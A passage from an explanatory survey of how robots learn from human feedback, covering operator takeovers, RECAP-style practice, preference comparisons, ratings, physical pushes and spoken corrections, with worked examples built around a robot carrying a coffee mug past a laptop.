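The lemon task had three stages: opening the drawer, putting the lemon in and closing the drawer. With demonstrations alone, the robot often managed one or two stages, but it completed all three only once in 75 trials, after training on 20 demonstrations. Five correction episodes helped far more on this task than 20 extra demonstrations. On the carrot task, they helped about as much as the extra demonstrations. On the towel task, HG-DAgger's corrections brought no improvement, while 20 more demonstrations nearly doubled the success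 rate.

These experiments suggest that takeovers work better than full demonstrations for long tasks in which the robot keeps failing at the same stage. A person watching the robot can concentrate on that stage, while a demonstrator who starts from the beginning spends most of her time on parts the robot can already do. The evidence is weaker for short tasks. All of the teachers were operators using research equipment, so the results are weak evidence of how well takeovers would work for an owner with a phone app.

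### Stepping in before the mistake

PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in when the person intervenes and in what the policy learns from the intervention. The operator wears a headset that overlays the gripper's predicted path on the real workspace as two coloured trails. The trails show the next 1.5 seconds of movement and update every half second. If they lead towards the pot before the robot has picked up the carrot, for example, the operator takes control before the robot moves that way.

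While she steers, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done. The software stores each rejected prediction, $A^-$, with the movement that the robot actually made from the same position, $A^+$. Let $\ell(A)$ be the policy's training error on a movement, so that a low value means the policy is likely to produce it. Besides continuing to copy the original demonstrations, the policy learns to reduce

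$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the method separates the two. The expression shrinks as the policy comes to fit the correction better than the movement the person rejected. HG-DAgger uses only $A^+$, so its policy learns what to do but not what to stop doing.

Over all tasks and amounts of data, PHIL raised the average success of a diffusion policy to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. The corresponding figures for X-VLA were 76.9% and 57.8%. Because those comparisons change both the timing and the learning method, Jiang and colleagues also varied each separately, using the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. The results below are averages over four tasks.

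| When the person stepped in | Policy copies corrections | Policy also learns to avoid rejected movements |
|---|---|---|
| When an error appeared or looked likely | 37% | 31% |
| Before an error, with the preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

Stepping in earlier made little difference when the policy only copied the corrections, but it helped when the policy also learned from the rejected predictions. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections worked almost as well as PHIL at its best and, on all four tasks, better than copying either kind alone. PHIL's own learning method performed very poorly on the same mixture, possibly because some of the preferred movements retreat from an error while others make direct progress, so the pairs give conflicting guidance.

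The mixture may work well with copying because a robot needs some practice at recovering, but not too much. Jiang and colleagues counted how often successful robots made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, such as backing away from a good grasp. Policies that copied late corrections did this 214 times in 120 episodes, compared with 21 times for policies that copied early corrections.

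RaC, a method that Zheyuan Hu and colleagues published in 2025, deliberately includes recoveries in its training data. When failure looks imminent, the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task. Hu and colleagues tested the method on hanging a shirt, sealing a container lid and packing a takeaway box. They reported that it outperformed earlier methods with about a tenth of the data-collection time. Intervening early produces tidier movements, but a robot trained without recoveries has not learned how to correct an error that the preview or the person misses.

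### RECAP: grading every action

Takeovers correct the problems a person notices, but they are less useful for slow, clumsy movements that still get the job done. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, which combines takeovers with the robot's own practice. The company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP and used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a successor to π0.5.

Each round begins with the robot attempting the task many times. People label every attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to fix mistakes. The labels determine the reward, which is −1 for each step except the last. The last step gets 0 in a success and a large penalty in a failure. The sum of the rewards from any moment onwards is minus the number of steps left in a successful attempt, and much lower in a failed one.

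A second network, called the value function, learns to predict that total from the camera images and the command. It assigns a probability to each of 201 bins instead of predicting a single number, so it can represent a situation that will probably end well but might end badly. The company scales the total to between −1 and 0. If the bins are equally wide, each covers about three seconds of a task with a maximum length of ten minutes.

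The value function then lets the software grade individual actions. Write $V(o_t)$ for its prediction at time $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward. The advantage of an action is

$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps for a mug trip, so the unscaled $V$ is −40. Ten steps later, it predicts 25 more. The advantage is $-10-25+40=5$, so the robot is five steps ahead of the original prediction. If it instead predicts 45 more, perhaps because the gripper has fumbled the handle, the advantage is $-10-45+40=-15$.

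During training, the policy receives a short text label with each action, which marks the action's advantage as positive or negative based on a threshold for the task. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. The policy therefore learns from both good and bad actions, but mainly produces the kind it has learned to associate with progress.

Bayes' rule shows what this does. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ describe the mixture of behaviour in the data, from people and from earlier policies. Then

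$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,P(\text{positive} \mid a, o).$$

Suppose 80% of the recorded actions in some situation are hesitant and turn out positive a quarter of the time, while 20% are direct and turn out positive three-quarters of the time. Multiplying each action's share by its rate of positive outcomes gives 0.20 and 0.15, so the policy acts directly about 43% of the time instead of 20%. But an action that never occurs in the data still has a probability of zero, however good it might be.

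A takeover can put such an action into the data. RECAP marks every action in a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This is reasonable if the operator is an expert, as the company assumes, but the method would also treat an owner's clumsy correction as an example to follow. Even with experts, the company does not expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, the quality of corrections varies, and they do little to improve subtle things such as speed.

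The company tested its own system on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. Throughput in the table means successful completions per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability. The success rates count only attempts completed within the time limit.

| Task | Time limit | Data from the robot's own work | Change in throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no takeovers | Up 50% | Above 90% after one round |
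| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no takeovers | Not separately stated | 97% |
| Fold a button-up shirt, after training on 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | Practice and takeovers | More than doubled | Below 90%, with failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Practice and takeovers | More than doubled | Above 90%, with failures roughly halved |
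| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with takeovers | Doubled after the second round | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

For the button-up shirt and the espresso, the baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These runs show more endurance than most laboratory tests, but they don't replace independent testing.

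### How much of the gain came from takeovers

The two T-shirt tests show that a robot can improve a good deal without takeovers. In the collar test, the company laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original policy fold it wrongly. Practice and success labels alone almost eliminated the error.

The results on the other tasks combine the effects of takeovers and practice. The company's main experiments do not include a box-folding or espresso robot that practised equally long without takeovers, so they do not show how much the takeovers added. The company says that takeovers fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, while practice refines the details. Its results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

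Practice also took a lot of human work. People reset the scene between attempts and rated the results on several measures of quality, so they were still teaching the robot even when it practised without takeovers. One round of box folding would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit.

The Chinese company Meituan has compared its own version of RECAP with takeover methods that need no value function. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026), an operator pauses the robot when it is close to failing, returns it to an earlier position and demonstrates a better continuation. The software keeps both versions. The policy then learns one kind of prediction from demonstrations and corrections, $a_+$, and another from the movements that people replaced, $a_-$. When the robot works, it combines them as

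$$a = a_- + 1.25\,(a_+ - a_-).$$

If the bad prediction keeps the gripper still and the good one moves it 4 cm to the left, the robot moves it 5 cm to the left, slightly past the good prediction and away from the bad one.

Meituan tested this by training a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable, using 200 demonstrations and 450 correction episodes. Its method succeeded in 70% of 30 trials, compared with 60% for its version of RECAP on the same data. HG-DAgger also did worse than Meituan's method. The difference from RECAP is only three trials, Meituan was testing its own method, and its version of RECAP left failed attempts out of the policy's training. Still, the result suggests that a policy can learn from paired corrections which movements to avoid, without a separate network to grade the movements.

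In another of Meituan's tests, a policy trained on 400 demonstrations of folding a garment never finished within the two-minute limit. Corrections from human takeovers improved it substantially, but the gains on folding and on placing lettered blocks soon levelled off as more corrections were added. Performance on the cable task was still improving when the last corrections were added. *Meituan-Robotics-0* does not report what the same number of extra demonstrations would have achieved.

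### Learning from failure without a teacher

A robot might also work out its own corrections. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction. The method first trains three models on videos of people: a policy, a model that predicts how an action will change the scene, and a model that estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then attempts its tasks, and its successes and failures help adapt the last two models to its own body.

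To correct a moment in a failed attempt, the software looks for a successful attempt that had made similar progress in a similar scene. It uses the successful attempt to steer the policy towards several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and selects the one that seems to bring the robot closest to success. The selected movement becomes a correction in the next round of training, so no person has to show what the robot should have done.

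Average success rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on two robots, including opening a rice cooker, taking a drink out of a microwave and putting socks in a drawer. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues' full system reached 85.3% success, compared with 41.3% for a policy that cloned expert demonstrations and 61.3% for RECAP without human corrections.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on π0.5, which had already learned the tasks from demonstrations. RECAP without human takeovers raised its success rate from 62.7% to 68.0%, while the new method raised it to 88.0%. RECAP may have gained little because it depends on the takeovers they left out. It may also need more practice than it got, since Physical Intelligence saw large gains without takeovers in its T-shirt tests. The developers of the new method ran this comparison themselves, as the companies did with theirs.

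These results are strong evidence that a robot can learn from its failures without a person correcting them. People are still part of the process, since the policy in the π0.5 test began with demonstrations and the method has to know which attempts succeeded. The method also corrects only failures that resemble some success. *Learning from Failure* (2026), which presents the method, notes that even a close match does not guarantee that the robot can recover.

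This limit is similar to the one in RECAP's formula, where practice can only make existing behaviour more common. If a robot succeeds at a difficult step in three attempts out of ten, it will soon have successes to learn from, and a takeover saves little time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes five minutes, it will need about 83 hours to produce one success, which a person could supply in a single takeover. Better pre-training leaves fewer steps this hard, so it should also reduce the need for takeovers, but opening a drawer with a new kind of handle could still be this difficult.

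Practice also improves only what the success label measures. If a trip counts as a success whenever the mug arrives upright at the far end of the table, the robot will learn to arrive faster, and the fastest path may cross the laptop. Physical Intelligence dealt with the collar by making it part of the definition of success, and then graded 1,200 attempts at folding one shirt. An owner who wants coffee kept away from her laptop would need a way to teach the robot that preference in far fewer trips.

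## Learning preferences from rankings, ratings and pushes

An owner can tell a robot a good deal in a few seconds by picking the better of two trips, pressing a button or pushing the arm aside. To apply that feedback to a table it has never seen, the robot has to treat the feedback as evidence about her reward function. In the mug example, it has to estimate $w$, the extra distance she would accept to keep coffee away from her laptop. Demonstrations on a clear table don't determine $w$.

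### What one answer reveals

Suppose the robot shows the owner two trips, A and B, and asks which she prefers. Most methods use the same model of noisy choices as inverse reinforcement learning does, in which people slip more often when the scores are close. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_B-R_A)}},$$

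where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are her scores for the trips and $\beta$ measures how consistently she chooses. At $\beta = 0$ she answers at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost never picks the worse trip.

Let A be the direct path over the laptop, B the 1.4 m detour, and $\beta = 2$. For a careless owner ($w=0$) the detour scores 0.4 lower, so he picks it with probability 0.31. For a careful owner ($w=1$) it scores 0.6 higher, so she picks it with probability 0.77. If the robot at first considers both kinds of owner equally likely and the person picks the detour, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is careful:

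$$\frac{0.5\times 0.77}{0.5\times 0.77+0.5\times 0.31}\approx 0.71.$$

A second, independent answer for the detour raises this to 0.86. If the robot replays the same two trips and she remembers her first answer, the second answer adds very little.

People also contradict themselves. If the owner's second answer favours the direct path, the robot's belief that she is careful drops from 0.71 to 0.45, so one slip more than cancels one good answer. The effect of a slip depends on the $\beta$ that the robot assumes. With $\beta = 10$, a single answer for the detour would raise that belief to 0.98. But a careless owner whose real $\beta$ is 2 gives that answer 31% of the time.

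A real task has several weights, each of which could take any value, but a choice between two trips provides at most one bit of information. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore uses demonstrations to get a rough idea of the weights and then refines it with comparisons. In numerical experiments, this method needed significantly less data than a standard method that used comparisons alone.

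### Choosing questions a person can answer

Some questions can't show how much the owner minds trips over the laptop, however accurately she answers them. Careful and careless owners choose in the same way when the table is clear. They also do so when both trips cross the laptop, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the $-w$ in each cancels. If a robot can offer only trips that cross the laptop, it will learn that she prefers the shorter one, but not how much she minds either.

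In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal, in which the robot asks the question that it expects to rule out the most candidate weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same trip twice gets the highest possible score, although the answer contains no information. This happens because the method favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict, and a choice between two identical trips is as unpredictable as a choice can be. The method works in practice only because the search for a question usually stops at some other, locally best choice. Even then the options can be nearly the same. For example, a robot trying to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

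Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which they write as

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's uncertainty about her own answer, averaged over the values of $w$ that the robot considers possible. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

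The robot learns faster by asking about paths that differ more in how much the owner likes them. The question about the laptop and the detour yields only 0.16 bits, because both kinds of owner often pick the path they like less. Suppose instead that the direct path crosses two laptops, each with a penalty of $w$, and that the way round both is 1 m longer. A careful owner then picks the detour 88% of the time and a careless one 12%, so the question yields 0.47 bits, about three times as much.

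In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. Participants had first ranked the features by importance to make their answers more consistent, so the answers of an owner without such preparation may be less consistent.

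Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers. In their version of the model, two trips must differ by some minimum amount before the person reliably notices. With a moderate threshold, the model predicts that a careful owner wrongly picks the direct path in the laptop question 10% of the time instead of 23%. A choice of the detour is then stronger evidence and raises the robot's belief to 0.79 instead of 0.71. The robot learns little from an "about equal" answer, because both kinds of owner would give it more than a third of the time. Even so, adding the option makes the question slightly more informative, at 0.18 bits instead of 0.16. An "about equal" answer also doesn't distinguish two good trips from two bad ones, a case that *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) likewise counts among the hard questions.

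The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the owner's attention from each question's expected information, and prove that the robot should stop once every question's expected information is less than its penalty. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.2 bits, the robot asks about the two laptops but not about the single laptop.

Working out the best question also takes computing time, so the owner may have to wait. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) shortens the wait by preparing several questions together, but then her answer to the first question can't influence the choice of the second.

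### Why a rating is hard to interpret

Rating a trip is easier for the owner than comparing two. She watches one trip and presses "good" or "bad" without having to remember another, and she can do this even if she can't steer the arm herself. The difficulty is deciding what the press means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes three interpretations that researchers have built into algorithms.

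The first approach treats each press as an ordinary reward, which the robot tries to accumulate. This can go wrong when the teacher approves often. If every approved step earns 0.5, a trip of 20 approved steps earns 10 and a trip of 10 earns 5, so the robot earns more reward by taking the longer trip.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, avoids this by assuming that the person has thought ahead. She presses "bad" as the mug turns towards the laptop because she can see where it is going. The robot learns to predict her rating of each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without adding up ratings over future steps.

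TAMER also assumes that the same action always deserves the same rating, but people often rate improvement. An owner may press "good" the first few times the arm swings wide, then stop because she now expects it. If the software records each press as 1 and each silence as 0, five presses followed by twenty silences average 0.2, and the robot's estimate of the wide swing falls. COACH, from 2017, instead treats a rating as a measure of how much better the action was than the robot's current behavior, so praise should fade as the robot improves. Tests with artificial feedback showed that these algorithms' success depends critically on whether the teacher rates in the way the algorithm assumes.

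Some teachers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, some mostly punish, and some do little of either. Experience of training pets can affect which they do. In one study, researchers changed what people meant by silence just by telling them how the learner would interpret it. So a robot can't reliably treat an owner's silence as approval.

An algorithm called Advise allows for mistaken presses. It assumes that each press is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is a good one is

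$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give a probability of 0.94. So do 21 "right" labels and 19 "wrong" ones, because the formula uses only the difference between the two counts. The formula is correct if the owner labels correctly 80% of the time, but such an even split suggests that she doesn't, or that two people with different tastes have been giving the labels.

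*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) presents CEILing, a method that uses ratings only to decide which movements the policy should copy. Every movement starts with a weight of 1. If the robot goes wrong in a way that the teacher can't easily fix, she presses a button, which sets the weight to 0 until she presses it again. If she can fix the problem, she steers the robot, and the corrected movements get a higher weight because they are rarer. After 10 demonstrations, a real robot learned manipulation tasks from camera images in under an hour. This makes ratings easier to interpret, because the teacher no longer has to express how good a movement was. But the robot learns nothing from the movements she rejects, and it still treats her silence as approval.

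### Learning from a push

If the mug is already heading for the laptop, an owner is more likely to push the arm than to wait for a question. Many robot arms yield to a push like a spring and return to the planned path when released, so the owner has to push again on every trip.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that the robot should treat a deliberate push as information about what the person wants. Their robot responds in three steps:

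1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. Nearby points move along with the point she pushed, while the start and the goal stay fixed. The robot takes this bent path as the one she would have preferred.
2. It compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that for the rest of the trip.

Write $\xi_r$ for the robot's planned path, $\xi_h$ for the bent one, $\Phi$ for the total of each feature along a path and $\theta$ for the weights. The second step is

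$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. The rule comes from looking for weights that make the bent path score as far above the planned one as possible, with a penalty for straying from the robot's previous estimate. A push therefore works like an answer to a comparison in which the owner made one of the options herself.

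In the mug example, suppose the robot starts with $w = 0$ and a push bends the path clear of the laptop. The crossing count $c$ falls from 1 to 0, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the estimate of $w$ rises to 0.5. The detour is the better path once $w$ exceeds 0.4, so the robot now goes round the laptop by itself. It would also go round a second laptop further along the table, whereas a robot that only bent its path without updating $w$ would not. In a simulated version of the laptop task, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections, fewer than the robot that only bent its path needed.

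Losey and colleagues then asked ten people to correct a real arm that carried a cup tilted, too high or over a laptop. Each person worked with the learning robot and with one that yielded and went back to its plan. People pushed the learning robot significantly less hard and for less time, and it followed the desired path more closely. Their average ratings were:

| Participants' rating (7 is best) | Robot that returned to its plan | Robot that learned |
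|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| It was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was no more predictable, perhaps because its whole path could change after a push. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

This is good evidence that people can communicate a simple wish by pushing the robot, but weaker evidence about personal preferences, because the researchers chose the goal and showed everyone the desired path beforehand. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and in each task the robot had only one weight to learn.

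### When a push changes more than the person meant

An arm with seven joints is hard to push precisely. Someone who presses the mug down towards the table may also tilt it, and the rule above then changes the weight on tilt as well as the weight on height. She has to push again to undo what she didn't mean to teach.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person means to change one thing at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes height by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, on a common scale, the robot ignores the tilt. In simulation, a clumsy teacher who kept pulling the cup towards himself had to correct the robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot learned from every feature the push changed. With a perfect teacher, the robot behaved the same under both methods.

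The remedy helped less consistently with twelve real people. When height and tilt both needed correcting, the robot that updated one weight at a time learned both more accurately. When only height needed correcting, it kept the tilt closer to the correct value but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. However, they pushed about as hard and for as long with either robot, and the robots did not differ significantly overall in how well they carried the cup.

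Under this rule, if a push meant to lower the mug by 0.3 happens to tilt it by 0.35, the robot learns only from the accidental tilt. The rule also treats every push as intentional, so the robot will learn from the contact even if someone only brushes past the arm.

### Combining demonstrations, corrections and rankings

A demonstration gives the outline of a task, a correction fixes part of it, and a ranking can settle a fine point that the owner couldn't demonstrate. Mehta and Losey combine all three by turning each into comparisons:

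- A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself, which the software generates.
- A corrected stretch of path should score higher than the robot's original stretch, and higher than distorted copies of the correction.
- A trip that the person ranked higher should score higher than the one she ranked lower. The software adds no distorted copies here, because the better of two trips may still be poor.

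For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the probability that the winner scores higher. The software trains three small neural networks to minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The networks learn a score for each situation from scratch, so nobody has to list the features. To ask a question, the robot looks for two trips where each network scores one clearly higher but the networks differ on which. A planner then finds the path with the highest average score.

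In simulations of carrying a cup low over a table or around a laptop, the robot learned more from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than from six signals of only one or two of these types. Corrections alone also worked better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its networks after each correction but receiving all the demonstrations at once.

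They then asked 15 people to teach a real arm, five for each of three tasks. Each person gave every robot six signals, and teaching took about ten minutes. The combined method came closer to the intended behaviour than two older reward-learning methods in all three tasks. It clearly beat behaviour cloning only in the task of keeping away from the user. Participants thought it had learned better than the cloned policy, but they were no more inclined to use it again and didn't significantly value being able to mix different kinds of feedback.

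Combining kinds of feedback can also reveal a teacher's limits. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so all her demonstrations stop short, though she could still recognise which of two movements reached it. They suggest that a robot might work out which kinds of feedback are biased by comparing them, but they have not built one that does.

### One person's preference or everybody's average

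Losey and colleagues' robot learned one or two weights during a trip, and Mehta and Losey's robot started afresh with each teacher. Both adapted to an individual, but neither carried over what it learned from one person to the next. The vision-language-action models of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, have learned a great deal from many people, and their developers use human judgements mainly to make one shared policy more reliable.

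The loss in Jiang and colleagues' PHIL is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the operator prefers her own movement to the one she rejected, if a movement's score is minus the policy's training error on it. The policy replaces the reward function, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate reward function, but the owner then has no $w$ to inspect or reset.

PHIL, Physical Intelligence's RECAP and Meituan's paired corrections do not record whose preference each judgement expresses. This does little harm when everyone agrees that the carrot belongs in the pot, but it matters when people disagree, as it does with pooled demonstrations. If a company asks the same mix of 70% careless and 30% careful owners the laptop question, about 45% of the answers will favour the detour, and the single $w$ that best fits them is 0.29. Because this is below 0.4, the robot will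 carry coffee over the laptop for every owner.

There are at least three ways to make a large model personal. The developer can give it a description of the user, as Li and colleagues did with π0.5. Each owner could tune her own copy of the policy, although the copy might lose some of its general skill. Or the shared policy could propose several routes, and a small reward function learned from each owner's answers and pushes could pick one. The third looks the most efficient, because the owner's feedback would have to set only a few weights, but it would work only if the policy proposed the route she wants.

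### When the robot has no feature for what the person minds

These calculations assume that the robot's model includes the true reason for a person's choice. Suppose the detour passes close to a child, and the careful owner minds that as much as she minds coffee over her laptop. She scores the detour $-1.4-1 = -2.4$ and the direct path $-2.0$, so she picks the detour with probability 0.31, just as a careless owner would. If the robot has no feature for the child, it can't distinguish the two owners. After ten independent questions of this kind, seven of them answered in favour of the direct path, it would assign a probability of more than 99% to her not caring about her laptop.

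Mehta and Losey compared their networks, which had no list of features, with a method that relied on one. They used 500 simulated people, each of whom gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions. The feature-based method did better when it had all three relevant features. When they removed one, it got worse with more answers, because it fit every answer using only the remaining two. In that case, the networks ended up closer to what the simulated people wanted.

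The results for demonstrations and corrections were similar. When the robot knew every relevant feature, feature-based methods did at least as well as Mehta and Losey's networks. With one feature missing, the networks did better at avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. A developer who can list everything owners care about should therefore use that list, but in a home it is likely to be incomplete.

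A more flexible formula helps with part of this problem. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) present a method that learns from comparisons without assuming that a score is a weighted sum of features. This would suit an owner who doesn't mind whether the mug passes 40 or 60 cm from the laptop but strongly objects to 5 cm. But no formula can account for something missing from the robot's input. If the robot doesn't register where the child is sitting, more rankings and pushes will keep misleading it, whereas her parent could state the problem in one sentence.

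## Corrections and instructions in ordinary language

A parent who sees the arm swing hot coffee past a child can say "keep away from my son", and so name something for which the robot has no feature. Whether the sentence helps depends on what the robot can do with it. An owner can use words in three ways:

- **To select a task.** "Take the mug to the far end" starts a trip.
- **To change the present movement.** "A bit to the left" matters for the next second or two, and the robot can forget it afterwards.
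- **To change future behaviour.** "Don't carry coffee over my laptop" should still count tomorrow, on a different table.

The wording doesn't always show which use she intends. "Not so close" could apply to this trip or to every trip. If the robot treats all such remarks as temporary, she will have to repeat herself every morning. If it treats them all as permanent, it may still avoid the left side of the table months after she has moved the plant that stood there.

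### Yell At Your Robot

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a system that used spoken corrections both immediately and for later training. It has two policies. The low-level policy takes camera images and a short verbal command, such as "pick up the bag", and outputs arm movements. The high-level policy looks at the last few seconds of images and chooses the next command from the phrases in its training data. When a person speaks, her words replace that choice:

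$$a_t \sim \pi_L(a \mid o_t, \ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} \text{the person's words} & \text{if she speaks,}\\ \text{the high-level policy's choice} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The software saves her words with the images from that moment and from the two seconds before, because people react late. The developers then retrain the high-level policy on these pairs together with the original data, so it learns to issue the same correction in a similar situation. This is HG-DAgger with sentences instead of joystick movements, so nobody has to steer the robot.

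The low-level policy stays fixed during this step, so it must already be able to do whatever the person asks. Shi and colleagues prepared it by having operators narrate their demonstrations, including their mistakes and recoveries. The operators pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The software then removed the moments just before each correction so that the robot would learn the recoveries without the mistakes.

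The tests used a two-armed robot and three long tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The gains below are in percentage points, and each range covers the successive stages of a task.

| Task | Success on the whole task before corrections | Gain while a person corrected the robot aloud | Gain after retraining, with nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items in a small bag | 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
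| Fill a bag with three snack ingredients | 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Wipe sticky sweets off a plate | 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes improvement "from 15% to 50%" and "from 15% to 45%". These numbers match the smallest and largest gains in the table, but they are easy to misread as success rates before and after.

The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. After retraining, the high-level policy began to give corrections itself, such as telling the low-level policy to open the gripper wider before a second attempt. But even with a person correcting it throughout, the robot often failed, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from better low-level skills. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) adds that the method needs specially collected data before the first correction can work.

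Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) designed one of its successors, *Hi Robot*, to understand remarks that no operator had recorded. They showed a vision-language model an image and the skill the robot performed next, such as picking up lettuce, and had it invent something a user might have said beforehand. The resulting robot put a bowl back down when a person said "that's not trash". An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged its choice of commands to be on average more than 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's across table clearing, sandwich making and shopping. A vision-language-action model working alone did not react to remarks in the middle of a task. However, the paper describes no later training on what users say, so an owner might have to repeat a remark the next day.

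In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), a person takes over and steers the robot while software adds up the gripper's displacement and converts the total into a verbal command. The system then trains on both the steering and the command. *ESI* (2026) replaces the human teacher with a multimodal model that makes task decisions and supplies corrections. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged and trains a second model to find the wording that makes that policy perform best.

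### What a correction to the present movement can repair

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of two vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misread a spatial reference such as "the middle bowl". In roughly a quarter, it picked the wrong object for some other reason, and in 5% to 7% it stopped after the first step of a longer task. In the remaining 22% or 23%, it went to the right place but moved too far or not far enough.

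Their method addresses only that last kind of failure. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds that movement to the policy's commands in later attempts.

On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, the method raised success at picking and placing a familiar object from 10 of 30 attempts to all 30 in each of two tests. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. The arm failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. In simulation, the method turned 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones into successes, but Kwon and colleagues did not check how many would have succeeded on a second attempt without a correction. They also wrote all the corrections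 themselves.

The robot replays the correction without any record of why the person gave it. In one simulated microwave task, adding the same movement to all 50 attempts fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail. "Further left" is good advice only for a mug that has drifted right, so a lasting correction has to include some indication of when it applies.

### FLEX: changing what the robot measures

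*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX for lasting corrections. It scores a path $\tau$ as

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\theta^\top\Phi(\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ holds their weights. A push in Losey and colleagues' method changes $\theta$ and leaves the list alone. FLEX uses sentences to edit the list, and then uses demonstrations to estimate the weights.

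Suppose the arm keeps track of its distance from the goal and from a wooden bowl, and its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, can make three edits:

1. **Add.** It checks whether the existing features account for the sentence. They don't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes a short program to calculate it.
2. **Generalise.** It infers the purpose of the correction, which is to protect devices from liquid, and rewrites the feature to cover everything with the property "electronic".
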